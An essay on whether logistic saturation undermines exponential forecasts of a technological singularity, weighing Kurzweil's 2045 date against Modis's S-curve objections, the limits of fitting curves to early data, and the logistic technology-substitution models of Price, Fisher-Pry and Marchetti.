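# Logistic-curve and saturation objections to exponential singularity forecasts

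## The forecasts and the objection in outline

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that human life afterwards bears little resemblance to human life before it. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes an early use of the word in this sense from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. Forecasters who put a date on the singularity usually plot some measure of progress, find that it has grown by a steady percentage for a long time, and extend the curve. The saturation objection is that such curves level off. Many things that grow follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then flattens, and its early part looks much like growth that will never level off.

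### Kurzweil's thesis and his dates

The best-known forecast that gives a date for the singularity comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and rests on his "law of accelerating returns". Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to build the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. He considers technology a continuation of biological evolution, with engineers using today's computers to design tomorrow's. He adds that success attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but he argues that another has taken over by then.

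Kurzweil models this with W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V, the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, so the growth rate rises over time. The solution he prints has an exponent that rises with the square of time, but his equations imply an exponent that rises exponentially, which is faster. For evidence he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

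Four years later, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) made the thesis famous. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. (Integrating the doubling continuously gives closer to 15,000, but the estimate is too rough for the difference to matter much.) He placed his readers near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive.

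In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds it unclear why any particular event should happen at that threshold, or why the human-level machines he expects around 2030 would not already be disruptive enough. That criticism seems right, and it matters for the objection because 2045 is the year an extended curve crosses a level Kurzweil chose. If the curve bends, it will cross that level at a different date or never reach it.

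In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. He still puts the singularity around 2045, when he expects people to have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers. He was holding to his forecast in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

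Kurzweil's main evidence in 2024 is that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out. In 2005 he said that information technology's power per dollar was doubling about every year, which would have multiplied it by some 260,000 over the eighteen years to 2023. A factor of 11,200 means one doubling every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. That is still enormous growth, but his model required the growth rate to rise, and it has, if anything, fallen. Two end points cannot show whether growth is still exponential at a slower rate or is starting to level off.

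### Three growth equations

The dispute depends on the difference between three kinds of growth. The quickest way to tell them apart is with a differential equation, which gives the rate of change of a quantity X in terms of its current size.

*Exponential growth* follows dX/dt = aX. The quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so it doubles at fixed intervals for ever.

*Logistic growth* follows dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M), where M is the ceiling. While X is tiny compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches M, that term and the growth rate fall towards zero. The solution is the S-shaped curve X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the inflection point, at which X is half of M and growth is fastest. The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis is a leading proponent of the saturation objection. His *Why the Singularity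 Cannot Happen* (2012) describes the rate of logistic growth as proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth still to come. He gives the example of rabbits in a fenced field, whose numbers grow slowly at first because few rabbits have few young, and slowly again once the grass runs short.

*Hyperbolic growth* follows dX/dt = cX². The percentage growth rate, cX, rises with X, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg describes an economic model by Michael Kremer that produces this kind of growth. In the model, technology improves in proportion to the number of people multiplied by the technology they already have, and better technology feeds more people, so population grows in proportion to its own square. The argument that AI will improve AI relies on a similar kind of feedback.

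The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles, or very nearly doubles, in its first ten years. The exponential and logistic columns both use a = 0.069 per year, the logistic ceiling is 100, and c is 0.05.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.9 | infinite |
| 30 | 8 | 7.5 | |
| 40 | 16 | 13.9 | |
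| 50 | 32 | 24.4 | |
| 60 | 64 | 39.3 | |
| 70 | 128 | 56.4 | |
| 80 | 256 | 72.1 | |
| 100 | 1,024 | 91.2 | |

For the first twenty years, the exponential and logistic columns are too close to tell apart with ordinary measurement error. By year 60 the exponential quantity is well over one and a half times the logistic one. The logistic quantity's percentage growth rate falls slowly from the start, but its yearly additions keep growing until about year 66, so an observer who watches those additions sees acceleration for most of a lifetime. The hyperbolic quantity starts with the lowest growth rate of the three, 5 percent a year against nearly 7 for the others, but each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the quantity grows without bound as year 20 approaches.

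Sandberg thinks it is too hasty to reject hyperbolic models only because no real quantity becomes infinite. Such a model can describe present growth well and still stop applying before the date at which it predicts an infinite value, just as the infinities in theories of gravity mark the limits of what those theories cover. World population, for example, followed a hyperbola until about 1970 and then deviated from it.

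Kurzweil borrows the word "singularity" from physics as a metaphor. He states that growth rates will remain finite, but will be so steep that they look vertical to an unenhanced human. Pointing out that infinite progress is impossible therefore does not refute his forecast.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" covers more than one forecast, and an argument that refutes one may not refute another. In a survey written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. Three of them matter most for the saturation objection.

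*Accelerating change* is exponential or faster growth of technology in general, with the economy and society carried along. Sandberg files Kurzweil here.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which intelligent systems improve themselves and so become better at improving themselves. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities could design a still better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities.

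Sandberg names Modis among those who use "singularity" to mean an *inflection point*, the moment on a large S-curve when change stops speeding up and starts to slow. In this sense, a singularity is the time of fastest change in history, with calmer times to follow.

The saturation objection is that change will reach an inflection point rather than accelerate endlessly. It bears much less directly on the forecast of an intelligence explosion, because that forecast rests on a mechanism that has not operated in the past. Sandberg concludes that historical data on the pace of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil combines the two forecasts. He gets his date from long-run trends, but he describes machines with access to their own design improving themselves in ever quicker cycles until people can no longer follow. Evidence that the trends are bending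 therefore challenges his date but may not affect the mechanism he describes.

### The objection and what it needs

Stripped down, the objection runs as follows.

1. Growth in a finite world has a ceiling.
2. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential.
3. So a trend that has looked exponential up to now does not support a forecast that extends it as an exponential.

Modis makes a stronger claim than these lines of argument require. He holds that every natural process that seems exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve, and that explosions are the only true exponentials.

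The first premise is less secure than it sounds. Exponential growth in anything made of matter has to end. Sandberg argues that even settling other stars would not sustain it, because nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually exceeds a cube. But cubic growth has no upper limit, so the argument shows that growth must eventually become slower than exponential, not that it must level off. A limit on knowledge is even harder to establish. If there are only finitely many useful facts to discover, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, and a logistic curve is a reasonable model. Sandberg offers this as a possibility, and nobody has measured how many such facts there are.

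In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil answers the premise by arguing that rabbits are a bad comparison because they run out of food and space. Technology draws on its own earlier products and on human ingenuity under changing market conditions, and Kurzweil considers both "relatively unbounded". He accepts, however, that the capacity of matter and energy for computing is a real limit.

Both sides agree that growth in computing must stop, but this doesn't settle the forecast for 2045. In the table's example, someone in year 20 might forecast a value of 64 for year 60. If the ceiling is 50, the quantity never reaches 64. If the ceiling is 100, it gets there about fifteen years late. If the ceiling is 10,000, it reaches 63.6 in year 60, so the forecast is right for practical purposes even though growth will eventually stop. Growth stops in all three cases, so the objection counts against a dated forecast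 only if growth will stop below the forecast level or not far above it.

Kurzweil thinks the ceiling is very high. In the 2005 questions and answers, he puts the ultimate capacity of a two-pound computer that stays cool at 10⁴² calculations per second, about ten quadrillion times that of all human brains combined. He accepts that limits exist but says "they're not very limiting". His view of when computing will reach them has changed. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach its physical limits in this century, but by 2005 he expected it to reach the limits of the whole solar system within the century. The curve he fitted in 2001 to the computing power that $1,000 buys supports the later view, since extending it gives 10⁴² calculations per second in about 2078. That is three decades after his predicted singularity, so a ceiling at that level would not change the date.

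An objector who wants to refute the 2045 forecast therefore has to add the premise that the ceiling is close. Modis tries to support that premise by locating the "knee" of the curve in three cases (American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip, and world population). He put it at between 7 and 13 percent of the eventual ceiling, which leaves room for growth by a factor of 14 at most. But an exponential has no knee, as Modis himself points out. The apparent bend moves when the vertical axis is rescaled, so locating it is a matter of judgement. The factor of 14 was also too small for computing power per dollar, the variable on which Kurzweil relies most. On Kurzweil's figures, it has grown by a factor of 11,200 since he announced the knee in 2005, which is 800 times Modis's limit. Modis fitted his curve to transistors per chip, a narrower measure that may well saturate at a different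 time, but he meant the limit to hold for every variable that might contribute to a singularity by mid-century.

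## Why early data cannot show where growth will stop

Anyone who says that a ceiling is close needs a way to estimate it. The obvious method, fitting a logistic curve to the growth so far and reading off the ceiling, M, works badly before the inflection point because of the logistic formula itself.

### How far the exponential overshoots

Write p for penetration, the share of the ceiling already reached, so that p = X/M. Early on, the logistic curve X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))) is almost identical to the exponential E = Me^(a(t − t₀)), which is the path the quantity would take if growth never slowed. To compare them, let u stand for e^(a(t − t₀)). Then E = Mu and X = Mu/(1 + u), so E is larger than X by a factor of 1 + u. The exponential's excess, relative to the logistic, is therefore u. And since p = u/(1 + u), a little rearranging gives

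u = p/(1 − p).

| Penetration | Excess of the exponential | Growth still to come | Doublings of the exponential before the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold | 4.2 |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold | 3.2 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold | 2.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5-fold | 2 |
| 33% | 50% | 3-fold | 1 |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold | 0 |

Modis published a longer list of the same percentages in 2012, but he mistakenly describes them as fractions of the ceiling instead of the logistic's current value. At 10 percent penetration, the gap between the exponential and the logistic is only about 1 percent of the ceiling.

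It is not unusual for measurements in long historical series to scatter by a factor of two. With that much scatter, a single measurement cannot distinguish an exponential from a logistic until the curves are a factor of two apart, which happens at the inflection point. Averaging many measurements helps, but only to a limited extent, because the forecaster has to estimate the starting growth rate from the same data. An exponential that grows 15 percent more slowly than the logistic did at first can stay within 15 percent of it from 1 percent penetration to 50 percent. In Modis's example of American oil, an exponential fitted cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, and by 1951 the logistic had reached around 20 percent of its ceiling.

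With enough precise data, a statistician could still detect the bend, because the points would lie below the fitted exponential at both ends and above it in the middle, but locating the ceiling would be harder.

### What a fit can recover

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is a(1 − p), where a is the starting rate and p is penetration, the fraction of the ceiling M already reached. At 10 percent penetration, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth from its starting value. Someone who can measure growth rates only to within a tenth therefore cannot tell 10 percent penetration from 1 percent, though the first leaves room for a tenfold increase and the second for a hundredfold one. Early data are enough to estimate a fairly well, but they barely constrain M, because doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve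 nearly unchanged.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a study of S-curves as forecasting tools, reaches the same conclusion for time series in general. S-curves often fit past data impressively, but they forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. They also tend to err by putting the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice today's level. Modis, who by his own count had made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits, had already warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that every fitting program is generally biased towards a low ceiling.

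In the early 1990s, Modis and a colleague, Alain Debecker, also tried to measure the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo study, testing their method on randomly generated data. *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), a page of extracts from Modis's book *Predictions* (1992), describes how they used a computer to generate "historical" data along known S-curves, add random deviations, and then try to recover the original curves. They varied the number of data points, the size of the errors and the share of the curve that the data covered.

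The published version, Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), draws on some 35,000 such fits and supplies look-up tables for the error on each parameter. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the fitted ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one nine times out of ten. (In 2007 Modis quoted the result with 95 percent confidence.)

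Returning to the study during the pandemic, Debecker and Modis (2020) reported in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* that when the data cover only the first 20 percent of the curve, a fitted growth rate that is 10 percent lower can go with a ceiling up to twice as high. The growth equation shows why. If the true growth rate a is 1.1 and penetration is 20 percent, current growth is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. If the fit puts a at 1.0, the same current growth implies 12 percent penetration, which raises the estimated ceiling by two-thirds. In the simulation, this link arises from the fitting, because random errors push the two estimates in opposite directions. It gives no reason to think that slower growth leads to a higher ceiling, although Debecker and Modis treat it as a real trade-off between speed and final size, like those in engines and chemical reactions.

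They concede the larger difficulty themselves, which is that early data can often fit curves with very different ceilings. By the time the data are good enough to show which ceiling is right, the forecast is less interesting.

The rule of thumb has two further limits. Debecker and Modis drew all their artificial data from logistic curves, so the quoted errors hold only if the real process is also logistic. And before applying the rule, a forecaster has to know that the data cover half the curve, which requires knowing the ceiling. The forecaster has only the fitted ceiling, and if fits tend to put the inflection point near the present, a series that has covered a twentieth of its curve can easily look as though it has covered half.

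### Two ceilings for world population

Modis's work on world population shows how much can go wrong. In 2012 he fitted a logistic to estimates from the year 0 to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, reached around the year 2700. Using the Monte Carlo study, he put the uncertainty at up to 75 percent either way with 90 percent confidence, a range of about 440 billion to 3 trillion. He also called the curve 23 percent complete, which cannot be right, because the population in 2000 was about six billion, or about a third of one percent of 1.75 trillion.

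In the same chapter he fitted a logistic to population from 1900 to 2009. This curve follows the data closely and levels off on a chart whose scale ends at 10 billion. His two population fits therefore give ceilings that differ by a factor of at least 175, and the lower ceiling lies far outside the error range of the higher. The longer series used fifty-year steps, which were too coarse to show the slowdown of the late twentieth century.

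Modis does not rely on the trillion figure, and says that statements about the year 2700 belong more to fiction than to science. He suggests that both fits could be right if further S-curves follow the present one. In that case, the ceiling of the twentieth-century curve would be only a pause. The data up to 2009 cannot show whether that ceiling is temporary or permanent.

### Forecasting the turning point of an epidemic

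Epidemics are a fairer test than population because the mechanism is better understood and the outcome is known within weeks. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added a confined group to the standard model of susceptible, infected and recovered people. They fitted it to Spain's daily count of active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. The model matched the past data well, but its 95 percent range for the future included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. The model's estimated chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak at all was only 26 percent.

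The peak came around 18 April. This doesn't show that the 26 percent figure was wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which may have changed the outcome. But nobody could have determined the date of the peak from the data before it.

Better records would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues fed their method complete, noiseless data generated by the model itself, the growing phase was still compatible with a wide range of outcomes. (Their method allowed for random error of unknown size. In principle, three exact points on a curve known to be logistic are enough to fix its ceiling.) Even after the real peak, the forecasts went wrong about two weeks ahead, and the projected end dates of the epidemic spanned around three months.

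In their model, confinement slows growth gradually, and the curve always bends downwards. Cases then peak and fall if the measures are strong enough, but keep growing exponentially at a slower rate if they are too weak. The most useful result for the singularity debate is that these two outcomes look alike while the curve is bending.

In 2005, Kurzweil described computing power per dollar as doubling every year. By 2023, that rate would have produced 23 times the growth he reports. If saturation on a logistic curve fully explained the gap, the formula above would put computing power per dollar at about 96 percent of its ceiling in 2023. But growth could also have slowed to a lower exponential rate, or the 2005 rate could have been too high from the start, and neither explanation implies a ceiling.

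Some epidemic forecasters predicted a specific ceiling. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted a Richards curve, a logistic curve with an extra parameter that lets its two halves differ, and predicted a final total of 1,760,569 cases in the United States. The actual count eventually rose many times higher. The paper included a warning that forecasts from limited early data are often "futile and misleading".

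For the countries in their pandemic study, Debecker and Modis fitted one logistic to the data up to the peak in daily cases and another to the whole first wave. The second had a higher ceiling. They conclude that lockdowns, by flattening the curve, increased the total number of infections. But the same pattern would appear if early fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis had described that bias thirteen years earlier, so it seems the first explanation to rule out.

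### How the error measure can pick the winner

Forecasters often choose between an exponential and a logistic by asking which fits the data better, but the answer depends on how they measure the misfit. The most common method adds up the squared gaps between data and curve, and on the raw scale, large values dominate that sum. If a quantity has grown from 1 to 64, a 10 percent miss at the end counts 4,096 times as much as a 10 percent miss at the start. The last few points therefore almost entirely determine the fit, and a recession or a bad year among them can look like the approach of a ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage misses count equally, so the early history has far more influence and can hide a bend that has only just begun.

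The choice of scale can change which curve fits better. In the table of growth equations in the previous section, the exponential is at 64 in year 60 and the logistic is at 39.3. Suppose the measured value is 51 and the earlier points fit both curves equally well. On the raw scale the logistic fits better, because it misses by 11.7 and the exponential misses by 13. In ratios the exponential fits better, because it is 25 percent above the measured value, while the measured value is 30 percent above the logistic. The right scale depends on whether the errors in the data have a constant size or grow in proportion to the quantity, and the forecaster has to decide that before fitting any curve.

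Kurzweil judged his exponential fit to American GDP by R², the square of the correlation between data and curve, which was close to 1. Modis objects that this is a poor measure because correlation measures only whether two things rise together along a line. A nearly flat line and a nearly vertical one correlate perfectly, though either would describe the other terribly. The criticism is sound, especially for growth curves, since almost any two that rise over the same period will correlate highly.

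Modis prefers chi-square, which divides each gap by the expected error of that data point before squaring and adding. On this measure, where lower is better, the logistic scored 1,112 for American GDP and the exponential 3,250, and he calls the logistic three times better. The result is weaker than it looks because an exponential is a logistic with an infinite ceiling, so the logistic can never score worse when both are fitted by the same measure. Its lead favors it only if the lead is larger than its extra parameter would produce anyway. A margin this wide would be large enough if the error estimates were right. But when the error estimates and the model are both correct, chi-square comes out close to the number of data points. Modis's chart covers roughly eighty years, so if he used yearly data, the score should be around 80. A score of 1,112 would mean either that the logistic is also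 a bad description or that he set the errors far too small.

Forecasters usually have to guess the errors in their data. Modis wrote in 2007 that it is unrealistic to determine a rigorous uncertainty for each point in data such as sales or oil discoveries. When he returned to the American AIDS figures after ten years, he found that some of his old data had been revised by up to 80 percent, so the 10 percent precision in his rule of thumb seems optimistic. To correct for the bias toward low ceilings, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling "within reason". This is sensible, but it makes the ceiling he reports depend partly on his judgement, and one forecast he made this way, for American Nobel laureates, was still 18 percent too low a decade later.

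### The argument from the knee

Modis's other argument for a nearby ceiling avoids curve fitting, at least in principle. He asks how far along its S-curve a trend must be if it looks exponential and has begun to matter. *There Will Be No Singularity* sets two bounds. The trend cannot be much above 13 percent of its ceiling, because by then the exponential is 15 percent too high and people would notice, and it cannot be below 10 percent, because growth at that stage cannot have a very serious impact on society. These bounds leave room for further growth by a factor of 7 to 10.

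The upper bound guarantees that at least a sevenfold increase is left, so it does not limit future growth. (The oil data suggest that this bound is too low in any case, since an exponential still fitted well at 20 percent.) Any limit comes from the floor of 10 percent, which Modis supports with an analogy to infant mortality: a seedling under a tenth of the tree's final height can easily be eaten by rabbits or stepped on.

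The three cases in the 2012 chapter do little to confirm it. He puts the knee of American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses used for personal transport and production was at 7 percent of its ceiling. He puts the knee for world population in the nineteenth century, at 8 percent. Both are below the 10 percent floor, so he raised his largest remaining growth factor from 10 to 14. For transistors per chip, he assumed a ceiling three doublings above the level at the time, based on expected growth, and that assumption alone gives his figure of 12.5 percent.

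An exponential curve has no knee, only an apparent bend that moves with the chart's scale. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that the curve therefore seems about to go vertical in whatever year the chart ends. Benjamin Franklin could have plotted the same trend in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was upon him. If the chart is extended by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical looks flat. Kelly was criticizing Kurzweil, who places the present near the knee, but the argument weakens Modis's use of the knee just as much. Modis accepts the mathematics and instead defines the knee as the moment when growth begins to have a very serious impact, a definition he admits is subjective.

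That definition measures impact by the share of the ceiling reached, but people feel the absolute size of what has grown. Modis anticipates this objection. He says a few centimetres may seem unimaginably large to a cell in the seedling's root, but the cell's point of view is the wrong one. It is hard to see which other point of view would suit a forecast about human life. His own long-term population fit illustrates the problem, because it puts the six billion people of the year 2000 at a third of one percent of their ceiling. By the 10 percent rule, they were still far too few to have any serious impact on society.

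## How the logistic school forecasts technology

The forecasters who brought logistic curves into the study of science and technology got around this difficulty by taking the ceiling from outside the data, often from simple arithmetic. They used the data only to estimate how fast growth was approaching that ceiling.

### Price and the size of science

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made the early case for saturation in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted scientists, journals and papers back to the seventeenth century and found that their numbers doubled every ten to fifteen years. Science had grown about a hundred-thousandfold, and he argued that it could not grow another hundredfold. He calculated that such growth would produce "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" and cost twice as much money as there was (quoted in Today in Science History).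 At the old rate, science would reach that point in less than a century, so growth had to slow before then.

Research would run out of money before it ran out of people. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, Price estimated that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the number of all scientists, while the cost of research rises as the square of the total. Cost therefore rises as the fourth power of the number of good scientists, so tripling their number multiplies the cost by 81. The United States was already spending about 2 percent of its national product on research, and multiplying that by 81 would take more than the entire national product.

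This argument does not depend on fitting a curve, so it is stronger than most arguments for a ceiling. But it establishes only an upper limit, and growth might stop far below that.

In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) also tried to predict when growth would slow. He first explained why it had been exponential. The average paper receives about one citation a year, and a new paper cites about twelve old ones, so the literature grows by about 8 percent a year. At that rate it would double in nine years, slightly faster than he had measured. He then argued that the passage from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. On any logistic curve, a quantity rises from 11 percent of its ceiling to 50 percent in three doubling times of the original exponential. Price dated the start of the slowdown in the United States, the Soviet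 Union and several European countries to about 1950, and so expected a virtual breakdown of the old pattern there between 1980 and 1995.

The rule removes the ceiling from the calculation, but it requires the forecaster to know when the slowdown began. At 11 percent penetration, the slowdown is still easy to mistake for a temporary dip.

The plateau Price predicted did not come. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, count about 3.5 million papers a year in mainstream scientific and medical journals and find that growth is still exponential. They call Price's prediction strikingly false. By 1965, however, Price was forecasting saturation only for the richest countries, and he thought developing countries could keep the world total doubling at its usual rate. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, argued that the exponential expansion of science had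 ended around 1970, but even if it had, the number of papers kept growing.

Price also thought a ceiling could be temporary. A curve near saturation might swing wildly, he thought, or "escalate", with a new S-curve starting from the ceiling of the old one. His example was the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages.

### The Fisher-Pry procedure

Market shares offer a firmer ceiling than Price had, because no product can have more than 100 percent of its market. Fisher and Pry (1971) built a forecasting method on this limit in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They assumed that once a new technology has taken a few percent of the market from an old one, it will take the rest along a logistic curve.

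Economists had already found S-curves in the spread of new products. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, trace the work back to Zvi Griliches, who showed in 1957 that hybrid corn replaced traditional seed along similar curves in different American states, though the start dates and durations differed. Edwin Mansfield then studied twelve industrial innovations and found that firms adopt an innovation faster when it is more profitable and slower when it needs more investment.

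The Fisher-Pry procedure has five steps.

1. Find the new technology's market share, f, in several years.
2. For each year, divide it by the old technology's share, to get f/(1 − f).
3. Take the natural logarithm and plot it against time.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(f/(1 − f)) = αt + β. The slope α gives the speed of the takeover, and β places it in time.
5. Extend the line and convert it back into shares.

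The points fall on a straight line because f/(1 − f) grows exponentially along the whole logistic curve, even as the share itself flattens. This is the ratio p/(1 − p) from the previous section, with the ceiling set at 100 percent.

Suppose a new technology has 2 percent of its market in year 0, 4 percent in year 5 and 8 percent in year 10.

| Year | Share f | f/(1 − f) | ln(f/(1 − f)) |
|---|---|---|---|
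| 0 | 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.042 | −3.18 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.087 | −2.44 |

The best-fitting straight line through these points is −3.90 + 0.145t. It reaches zero, or half the market, in year 27 and 2.20, or 90 percent of the market, in year 42. The forecast is stable for such early data. If the last reading had been 7 percent instead of 8, the date for half the market would move only to year 30.

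The stability comes from the 1 in the formula, which sets the ceiling at 100 percent. The three shares double exactly every five years, so an exponential fits them perfectly and they show no sign of a slowdown. The slowdown comes from the forecaster's assumed ceiling. If 40 percent of buyers will never switch, the true ceiling is 60 percent, and plotting ln(f/(0.6 − f)) gives a line that is almost as straight. On that line, the technology reaches 40 percent of the market in year 27 and never exceeds 60 percent.

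### Several competitors at once

Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. The Fisher-Pry model could not handle this, because if oil and gas both rise along curves that end at 100 percent, their shares eventually add up to more than the whole market.

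Their solution was to model each energy source in stages. A new source grows along its own Fisher-Pry line until it becomes the oldest source still gaining share. The model then assigns it whatever share the other sources leave. Suppose wood has 3 percent and coal 30 percent, both falling, while gas has 18 percent and nuclear power 1 percent, both rising. Oil then gets the remaining 48 percent. Once gas and nuclear power together gain share faster than wood and coal lose it, oil's share peaks and starts to fall.

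Marchetti and Nakicenovic then need a rule for when oil's decline becomes logistic. On the logarithmic plot, oil's path bends over at the peak and gradually straightens on the way down. They pick the point where the ratio of the path's curvature to its slope reaches its minimum, and extend a straight line downwards from there. They chose this rule because it matched several past substitutions, and did not derive it from a theory of markets. Once oil's decline is logistic, gas, the next-oldest source, becomes the remainder.

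The model also assumes that newcomers have no effect on sources already in logistic decline. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic raised nuclear power's assumed share of world energy in 2000 from 6 to 10 percent, most of the difference came from gas, while oil's share changed little and coal's did not change. Coal could not have responded because it was already declining in the model, but they found its insensitivity "refreshing", given the quarrels between the coal and nuclear industries.

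### The fit to a century of energy use

For the world as a whole, Marchetti and Nakicenovic used figures from 1860 to 1974 and converted every fuel into tons of coal equivalent. They also fitted data for individual countries and smaller markets such as electricity generation and coal mining, about 300 examples from 60 data sets. The fuels showed a consistent pattern when measured as shares of the total, though not in absolute amounts, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic describe the world fit as apparently perfect. A new source took about a hundred years to go from 1 percent of the world market to 50 percent, while oil took about 25 years to do the same in West Germany.

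They also ran a more demanding test, fitting the curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and comparing the extrapolations with what followed. The curves were still close to the data half a century later. The largest error they report was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, which had only 2 percent of the market in 1920.

That is an impressive result from twenty years of data, given the depression and world war that followed. But it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in 1920 would have been, because Marchetti and Nakicenovic already had the later record when they worked out the model's rules. The period was also easier to forecast because no new source reached a significant share of the world market before 1970.

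Some of the national fits required leaving out data. For France they suggested "cancelling" the five years of German occupation, after which everything would fit again. British gas went from 1 percent of the market in 1968 to 10 percent in 1970 because it could use the existing pipes for town gas, so they estimated its trend only from the points after 1969. Both decisions are reasonable, but a forecaster working before the event could not have made them. The close fit to past data also did not guarantee accurate forecasts. They predicted a fairly rapid phase-out of coal, which is still a major fuel.

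### Can two early constants settle the outcome?

The school's boldest claim is that α and β, once known, fix the rest of a technology's course. Marchetti and Nakicenovic point out that two data points are enough to draw the line, so the others only reduce noise. After a war or price shock pushes a fuel off its line, the fuel returns to it, as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Marchetti and Nakicenovic argue that forecasters could have used data up to 1965 to predict the peak in West German oil use around 1973, so the oil crisis of that year did not cause it.

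Modis puts the claim more generally, writing that no niche in nature was ever left partly filled "under natural circumstances". He counts an event as natural if events of its kind occurred during the years the data cover. If competitors often launched strong new products in those years, another launch should not disturb the forecast, whereas a nuclear war would. The definition is useful, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a forecaster can usually blame a failed forecast on some new kind of event.

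The energy model contradicts the original claim. Fisher and Pry assumed that a substitution runs to completion, but in the world data no fuel's share rose above about 60 to 70 percent before a newer fuel began to displace it. Based on its two constants alone, oil's share would have risen to 100 percent. Its peak depended on the constants for gas and nuclear power, and the model cannot predict when a new source will appear.

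The constants are also hard to measure early. Outside investment often pushes a new source quickly to 2 or 3 percent of the market, after which the source has to support itself financially and its growth slows. Gas sometimes kept its early pace until it reached 10 percent. Where the later slope was unknown, Marchetti and Nakicenovic often borrowed one from earlier substitutions in the same market. For nuclear power, the source whose future was most in dispute, they estimated the slope from progress to date and official construction plans.

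There was also no agreed theory of why the constants should stay constant. In *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, another IIASA paper, Spinrad accepted that market substitution was a fact but wrote that the theoretical basis of its logistic form was "not well established". He compared two models of the process and noted that all their parameters could change over time without violating the reasoning behind the models. If so, a long straight line is evidence that conditions have been steady but gives only limited assurance that they will remain so.

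### Market share and capability

The case for logistic forecasting is strongest for market shares, which cannot exceed 100 percent. That limit does not apply to the total size of the market. World energy use, including wood, grew fairly steadily at 2.2 percent a year until the Second World War, doubling every 32 years, while the shares of individual fuels rose and fell along S-curves. A fuel that holds a constant 60 percent of such a market also doubles its output every 32 years, even though its share has saturated. Output does not necessarily fall when share does. Coal's share of American energy peaked around 1920, but the country mined roughly half a billion tons a year for the next fifty years.

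Technological capability, meaning what a machine can do or how much of that a dollar buys, is even less like a market share. The logistic equation suits the spread of a technology because each adoption leaves one fewer potential adopter. In his 2012 chapter, Modis cites Fisher and Pry on the spread of technologies, then applies the same curve to the number of transistors on a chip. But those transistors don't come from a fixed stock, so the definition of the quantity sets no ceiling and Modis had to assume one.

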